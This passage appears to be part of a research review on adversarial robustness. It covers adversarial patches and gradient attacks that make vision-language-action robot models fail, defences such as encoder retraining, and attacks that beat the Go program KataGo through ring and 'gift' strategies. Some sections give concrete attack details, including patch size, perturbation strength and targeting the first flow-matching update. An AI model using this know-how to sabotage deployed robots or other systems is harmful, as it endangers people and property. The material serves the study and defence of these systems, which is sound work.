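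The action head is a less likely culprit. RD-VLA's final layer shrinks any change in its input to at most about 9% of its size, so the amplification must happen earlier. (For OpenVLA-OFT's head, the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is 856, far above the amplification of 0.56 measured for the whole model.)

DeepThinkVLA's head chooses each number in the action from 2,048 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this rounding blocks small errors. But the values are only about 0.001 apart, and image noise changed the model's actions by an average of 0.368, so rounding can't have absorbed much of the noise.

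The most direct control switched off DeepThinkVLA's written plan and left the rest of the model unchanged. Under image noise, success was 92.7% with the plan and 91.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An equivalence test indicated that any real effect was smaller than five percentage points in either direction. The plan therefore doesn't seem to be what makes DeepThinkVLA robust to noise, although an empty plan is an unusual input for a model that normally writes one, and this might have hidden a small benefit. The experiment didn't include the ten-step attack, so the plan might still contribute to the model's lead over OpenVLA-OFT under that attack.

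RD-VLA also does badly when there is no attacker. Trinh and colleagues tested the models on LIBERO-Plus, which makes realistic changes to the tasks. With new background textures, RD-VLA succeeded in 12.1% of attempts, while the other two succeeded in more than 76%. With reworded instructions, RD-VLA succeeded in 25.4%, DeepThinkVLA in 72.5% and OpenVLA-OFT in 85.0%. This pattern would result from a loop that magnifies every change in its input, but also from a small model that has learned little beyond its training tasks. When the robot's arm started in a different position, all three models did poorly, and RD-VLA's disadvantage was much smaller.

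### Were the attacks equally strong?

DeepThinkVLA's 49.8% under the ten-step attack may overstate its robustness. In another experiment, Trinh and colleagues modified the attack so that the resulting actions would look normal to a monitoring program. This extra goal should, if anything, make the attack less harmful. Yet on one group of tasks, DeepThinkVLA's success rate was 68.0% under the standard attack and only 48.7% under the modified one, so the standard attack must have missed much more harmful perturbations. On another group, the success rate barely changed.

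One reason may be that the attack didn't target the written plan. Trinh and colleagues calculated a one-step perturbation for DeepThinkVLA while keeping its original plan fixed, then had the model generate a new plan from the altered image. An attacker who also tried to corrupt the new plan might do more damage.

They were more concerned about gradient masking in OpenVLA-OFT, because the one-step and ten-step attacks gave such different results. Averaging the gradients over two slightly shifted and brightened copies of each image lowered success under the ten-step attack by only 1.7 points. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 95.5% of attempts. They concluded that a sharply curved loss function, not masking, explains the difference between the one-step and ten-step results.

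The gradient-free test adds little evidence because it used only 100 queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so an attack that learns by trial and error has little chance of finding a harmful combination in 100 attempts. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually average gradients over 8 to 16 copies and that their evidence isn't conclusive. But the ten-step attack greatly harms OpenVLA-OFT's performance, so any gradient masking would only mean that the model is even less robust than it appears.

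RD-VLA's collapse is the most reliable of these results because it also occurs under random noise, so it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. Its cause is less certain. Trinh and colleagues tested one model of each kind and say their conclusions apply only to those models. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers could train several pairs of VLAs matched in size, backbone and training data, with a loop in only one model of each pair, and then design new attacks for each model.

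### A patch that targets the vision encoder

An attacker may not know how a robot reasons or which action head it uses. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the weights of the VLA's encoders. This is still a lot of access, but developers often build VLAs from public encoders that an attacker could download.

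The attack creates a square patch that works across many images. The vision encoder represents each part of an image as a vector. The patch moves these vectors away from their normal values and changes how closely they match the vectors for the words in the instruction. Xu and colleagues' patches are 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a typical input image.

They tested the attack on LIBERO against OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, another widely used VLA. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four task groups, so higher numbers mean a less robust model.

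| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| OpenVLA with the defence | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% |

π0 was the most robust, but Xu and colleagues don't credit its architecture. OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which gives them a second view of the scene. (Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view.) The optimised patches also tended to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance, because it occupies much of nearly every training image from a fixed camera. π0's developers included wrist-camera images from the start of its robot training, while OpenVLA-OFT's added them only during fine-tuning. On this account, π0's advantage comes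 from its data.

The proposed defence retrains only the vision encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, *v* a clean image and *v*′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

½ ‖E(*v*) − E₀(*v*)‖² + ½ ‖E(*v*′) − E₀(*v*)‖².

The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images close to the original. The second trains the encoder to produce nearly the same output when a patch is present. The rest of the VLA needs no retraining. During training, the attack keeps improving its patch and restarts from a random one every 1,000 steps, so the encoder is trained on a variety of patches.

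The defence reduced OpenVLA's failure rate under attack from 100% to 65.8% and hardly affected its performance without a patch. It also helped against two older attacks designed specifically for OpenVLA, reducing their failure rates from about 97% each to 78.3% and 61.4%. One of the older attacks thus caused more failures in the defended model than the attack used in its training. Xu and colleagues don't state in their main text whether they designed new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused old patches, new ones could probably cause more failures.

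### Does the action head matter?

π0 differs from OpenVLA in its action head too. OpenVLA divides each part of a movement into a fixed set of values and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. According to *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), FAST, a newer token method, converts a whole sequence of movements into tokens, while OpenVLA-OFT predicts the numbers in the movement directly. π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement over several steps. Diffusion heads also start from random numbers, but *X-DiffVLA* (2026) explains that flow matching usually needs fewer steps.

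The choice of action head can matter even without an attacker. If half the demonstrations show a robot arm passing to the left of a cup and half to the right, a head that predicts the action values directly may learn the average and steer the arm into the cup. A diffusion or flow-matching head can learn both routes and pick one.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test of robustness. It compares π0 with π0-FAST, which has the same vision-language backbone but produces tokens. Across 17 kinds of disturbance, π0's average success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher than π0-FAST's and 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA's. Guo and colleagues conclude that π0's head probably makes it more robust. The 5.1-point gap is the relevant one, because OpenVLA differs from π0 in many other ways.

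Most of the 17 disturbances were random or fixed changes, such as blurred images, reworded instructions and errors added to the robot's movements, so they don't show how the heads compare against an attacker who searches for the most harmful change. The advantage was also small compared with the effect of training. Guo and colleagues' training method, which exposes the model to harmful disturbances, raised π0's average success under the same 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6% and OpenVLA's by 13.2 points.

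In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) argue that the robustness reported for flow-matching models is largely an illusion, because earlier attacks ignored how these models produce movements. π0 starts with a random sequence of movements A and updates it ten times:

A ← A + (1/10) · *v*(A, *o*).

Here *o* is everything the model observes, and *v* is the network's estimate of the direction in which to change the movements. Tae and Lee designed a patch to change *v* as much as possible at the first update. An error there carries into the remaining nine updates.

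The attack placed one patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's view, covering about 2% of the image. The patch was made using only one group of LIBERO tasks, then used unchanged on all four groups. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the models' normal success rates.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5, its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Older attack designed for OpenVLA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
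| Xu and colleagues' attack | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Tae and Lee's attack | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Tae and Lee used larger patches for every test on π0.5 and for Xu and colleagues' attack on π0, where the small size had no effect. In five π0 runs they examined closely, the patch made the robot close its gripper within the first seven control steps, before it was near any object, instead of around step 46 as it normally did. The robot then moved through the scene with its gripper shut and never picked anything up.

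Attacking more of the ten updates made the patch weaker. A patch designed for the first three reduced π0's success by 77.5%, and one designed for the first five reduced it by 79.7%. The change to the patch that most disrupts an early update can partly undo the damage to a later one, so targeting both weakens the attack on each. Fu and colleagues found a similar conflict when they gave their attack on vision transformers two goals at once.

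The attack's effect also depended on how much each pixel in the patch could change. When Tae and Lee allowed a change of at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack reduced π0's success by no more than 8.2%. At 0.1, the reduction was 97%, so an evaluator who tested only up to 0.05 would have missed almost all of the weakness.

These results undermine the claim that flow matching protects a robot from attackers, but they don't show that flow-matching heads are less robust than others. Tae and Lee attacked only flow-matching models, and the token-based OpenVLA had already failed every task under Xu and colleagues' patch.

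Changing the head may not stop patches made for a related model either. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch designed on OpenVLA almost completely disabled a version of OpenVLA-OFT, which inherits much of OpenVLA's network but has a different head. By contrast, Tae and Lee's patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, which have the same type of head. A patch made for π0 reduced π0.5's success by only 8.9%, and one made for π0.5 reduced π0's by 24.7%. Shared weights may therefore matter more for transfer than a shared type of head, although the studies used different attacks.

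No published study appears to compare token, diffusion and flow-matching heads on the same backbone, trained on the same demonstrations, with a new attack designed for each. *X-DiffVLA* reports an advantage for diffusion over flow matching, but in adapting a model to different robots, not in resisting attacks.

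## How do training and search compare with architecture as defences?

Tseng and colleagues compared three defences in Go by using the same method to train new attacks against each: KataGo networks trained on ring positions, a network hardened in nine rounds of attack and defence, and their own transformer. Each defence almost completely stopped the original cyclic adversary but lost to a retrained one. More search lowered the retrained adversaries' win rates but didn't make any of these networks safe.

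### Practising on ring positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other forms of the attack.

This worked against the original adversary, which Wang and colleagues found won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. After they retrained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

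Tseng and colleagues retrained this adversary against newer KataGo networks until it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the adversary's games to the training, and the adversary then won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network. Another retrained adversary, which builds a larger and more elongated ring, beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 9% as much compute as training the network, including the training inherited from earlier adversaries. The final stage took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the network's training compute.

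Wang and colleagues had thought that much more practice on rings might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much computation. The later attacks don't support this so far. The three rounds of retraining the attack took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days, although the May 2024 network had practised on rings for 4.7 times as much training data as the May 2023 one. The drop in GPU-days doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that their first adversary learned slowly because it had a long training schedule and had settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

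KataGo's architecture changed during this contest too. The May 2023 network has 60 standard convolutional blocks, while the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 have 18 blocks of a newer convolutional design. The newer networks play better for the same amount of computation per move, but they still misjudge rings. The new blocks might have helped a little, but the newer networks had also trained more on rings, so the results can't separate the two effects.

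Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten earlier programs, also learned the new attacks. According to the research team's web page *Positional adversarial training*, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the narrow form of the attack. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Training against known rings had left the network vulnerable to a form of the attack that was easier for a person to carry out.

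### The gift attack

When an adversary that uses a cyclic attack is retrained, it usually finds another cyclic attack. To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The retrained adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

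The adversary first creates a group that would die if KataGo played correctly. KataGo then plays a pointless move next to this group, which lets the adversary capture two KataGo stones by playing one. Capturing that one stone in return would restore the board to its state before the pointless move. The "superko" rule forbids repeating an earlier position, so KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary then gives its group a second eye, and the group lives.

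In a game on the web page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm at that point. After move 263 gave the adversary's group one eye, offering two stones again would be disastrous, but KataGo did so at move 344. It repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost the game. Offering the stones would have gained KataGo nothing even without the superko rule.

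The network's input marks moves that superko forbids, but presumably only once they are forbidden, so KataGo has to predict the problem before it makes the gift. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge these positions too, which suggests that the newer blocks didn't create the weakness. But the adversary is highly specialised, and it won no games against the original 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. After the developer added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

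### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could train the network against an attack only after someone had found that attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to find attacks systematically by training a victim and an adversary in turn. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

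In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against its training adversary when it used 256 visits. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries, partly because its training data included games from every previous round. But the ninth-round adversary, which the victim had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries used rings, which differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against them all, but the victim seems to have learned each variation without learning the general rule. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The two networks therefore shared some mistakes, despite their different training methods and convolutional designs.

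The ninth adversary had trained against earlier versions of the victim, which gave it an unusual advantage. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary without access to those versions, starting from the early adversary that had not learned to build rings. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, after training with 5% as much compute as the victim.

This adversary discovered rings for itself. The victim's rings contain "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two points. This is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. The adversary waits until the ring has almost no liberties left and then threatens to cut a joint. The victim fills the gap to stay connected, but this uses up the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The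 victim could have avoided this by capturing some of the adversary's stones instead.

The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become robust if it trained against enough attacks, but finding them is now the bottleneck. In rounds five to eight, the adversaries never got beyond victims using 64 visits, and three of the four did poorly against stronger search. The ninth adversary beat all the victims from those rounds, so those victims were probably no more robust than the final one. The earlier adversaries seem to have got stuck refining weak strategies.

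Hardening also made the victim weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of games to the original network, although it remained far stronger than any human.

### What more search can do

More search helped against every adversary, but by very different amounts. The last adversary in the table begins its games by passing several times. Tseng and colleagues trained it to further test the final victim from the nine rounds.

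| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
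| Final victim of the nine rounds | Passing at the start | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 |

The gift attack also becomes much less effective above 1,024 visits. The damage follows only a few moves after the gift, so a modest search can find it. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to see the consequences, which is harder to achieve as KataGo searches more.

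The decisive mistake with a ring can come many moves before the capture. The adversary can increase this distance by giving its surrounding groups more liberties, as Pelrine did against the transformer. The search also relies on the network that made the mistake, so if the network evaluates the ring as safe and gives the saving moves low priority, most visits go to other moves. The search corrects the error only if it follows some line far enough for the danger to become obvious.

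An attacker can train against less search than the victim will use in play. The adversary with the larger ring never faced more than 1,024 visits in training, but it won most games against 65,536 visits. Search increases the compute needed to train an attack, but the defender has to run the extra search in every game.

The adversaries won by exploiting their victims' mistakes, not just by searching more. They had used 600 visits per move against victims using 512, so Tseng and colleagues tested the gift, bamboo-joint and passing adversaries with less search. With 64 visits, these adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games, and with no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

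### Why the results do not rank the defences

It is tempting to read the results at 65,536 visits as a ranking.

| Victim | Games lost to its strongest adversary | Victim's training, GPU-days | Final stage of the attack, GPU-days | Adversary's total compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 41,511 | 293 | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 42% | 28,296 | 1,005 | 26% |
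| Transformer | 78% | 563 | 409 | 467% |

The transformer looks like the least robust of the three defences by win rate, but the most robust by the adversary's share of compute. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the defence.

Comparing the networks at equal search is misleading because they differ in strength. The May 2024 network plays above the best human level with only 64 visits, while the transformer needs tens of thousands. Comparing attack compute as a share of the victim's training compute is just as misleading, because the transformer had so little training. The 293 GPU-days spent on the final attack against the May 2024 network would be 52% of the transformer's training compute. For the victim trained over nine rounds, the 28,296 GPU-days also include the compute used to train the adversaries it practised against.

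The attackers had different starting points as well. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was trained from one that could already beat an earlier KataGo network trained on rings. The adversary used against the transformer was trained from the original cyclic adversary, and the ninth adversary started with eight rounds of training against related victims. Tseng and colleagues also stopped training against the May 2024 network while the adversary was still improving, so more training might have raised its win rate above 56%.

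The fairest available comparison is between the 2022 KataGo network and the version hardened over nine rounds of adversarial training, because they have the same architecture. At 4,096 visits, the original network lost 97% of games to the original adversary, and the hardened one lost 59% to the ninth adversary, which had trained for more than three times as long. This suggests that adversarial training gave partial protection. There is no equally good comparison for replacing convolution with attention.

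### Is self-play the problem?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes KataGo's mistake on rings. If they are right, training against more varied opponents might make a program more robust.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the danger of self-play. A policy that always makes the same move loses every round to an opponent who plays the right reply. If each new version only learns to beat the last one, the policy can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without becoming less exploitable.

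Fictitious play avoids this cycle by training each new policy against the average of all the previous ones. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches one third for each move, which no opponent can exploit. A related approach keeps a population of policies, calculates an equilibrium mixture of them, and adds a new policy trained to beat that mixture. Both are guaranteed to converge if each new policy is a true best response, but each step requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and many steps may be needed.

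Go doesn't require players to randomise, so the more likely problem is a local equilibrium, in which neither copy gains by changing its play slightly. For example, both might overestimate the safety of rings. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether more varied opponents would help a policy escape such equilibria. They used two small games and trained new adversaries against each finished policy.

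Czempin and Gleave tested population training as a defence in two games. In the first, players tag each other with beams of light on a grid. Policies trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million on average. Czempin and Gleave then trained policies against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Adversaries generally needed more training steps to beat policies trained against larger populations, though the results were noisy. In the second game, one player tries to find a target that only its opponent knows. There, training against two opponents gave about as much protection as training against larger populations.

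Training a policy against a population of 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps as self-play, because every opponent trains for as long as the main policy. An attack lasting 50 million steps would take only about 2.5% as many steps as this defence. Czempin and Gleave didn't test whether self-play would have become equally robust with the same total compute.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) replaces ordinary self-play with training guided by a running average that moves as the policy learns. In tests with newly trained attackers, the method helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles. In a board game without such cycles, ordinary self-play produced the hardest policy to exploit, and attackers won only 25% of games against it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a Liar's Poker program also became harder to exploit as self-play continued. The attackers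 may have been too weak to find the later versions' mistakes, as may have happened in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiments, but the result counts against the idea that self-play always makes programs more vulnerable.

Methods that aim directly at equilibrium are improving. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such methods that learn to play two-player Atari games. One trains a dedicated exploiter alongside the main policy. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add policies to a population based on how well the enlarged population represents the whole game. They report lower exploitability with far fewer additions than earlier population methods. Another equilibrium method has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go.

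Tseng and colleagues leave the use of such methods in Go to future research. Their nine-round experiment gives some reason for caution, because the final victim still misjudged new rings after playing against a series of adversaries. But those adversaries all descended from one cyclic attack, so they were much less varied than a good population would be. Training against more varied opponents might also fail if the network's architecture makes the right rule hard to learn.

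### Can adversarial training make a policy less robust?

Outside Go, adversarial training usually prepares a policy for small changes to its observations. Korkmaz (2023) argues in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that such training can make Atari policies less robust to natural changes, such as a brighter or slightly rotated screen. She compared ordinary policies with policies trained by two adversarial methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. SA-DDQN penalises a policy if a small change to the pixels could make another action score higher than the one it would normally choose. RADIAL calculates how far such a change could move each action's estimated value and penalises overlaps between the resulting ranges.

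The table shows the damage each change did in Bank Heist, where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means total collapse.

| Change to the screen | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Change of perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
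| Shift by a pixel | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures don't support her claim. Nearly every policy collapsed, so most rows can't show which training method is better, and the one large difference favours adversarial training. In Pong, where policies also collapsed under most changes, both adversarially trained policies again handled blur better than the ordinary one.

The evidence for the claim comes from a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made an adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one. Adversarially trained policies also did worse over a wide range of changes in contrast, rotation and compression. So adversarial training can make a policy more fragile, depending on the kind and strength of the change.

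To explain this, Korkmaz argues that training against adversarial perturbations, which mostly add fine, high-frequency detail to an image, leaves a policy more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies, such as an overall increase in brightness. This fits the brightness result, but it doesn't explain why SA-DDQN coped very well with blur in Bank Heist and collapsed under compression, since both remove fine detail.

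She goes further and concludes that work on adversarial training has been misdirected. That doesn't follow, because none of these natural changes comes from an attacker searching for the perturbation that most harms a particular policy. A policy could cope well with a brighter screen and still fail when an attacker makes changes too small to see. Developers who use adversarial training should therefore test natural changes separately, at several strengths, rather than assume that protection against one kind of disturbance extends to others.
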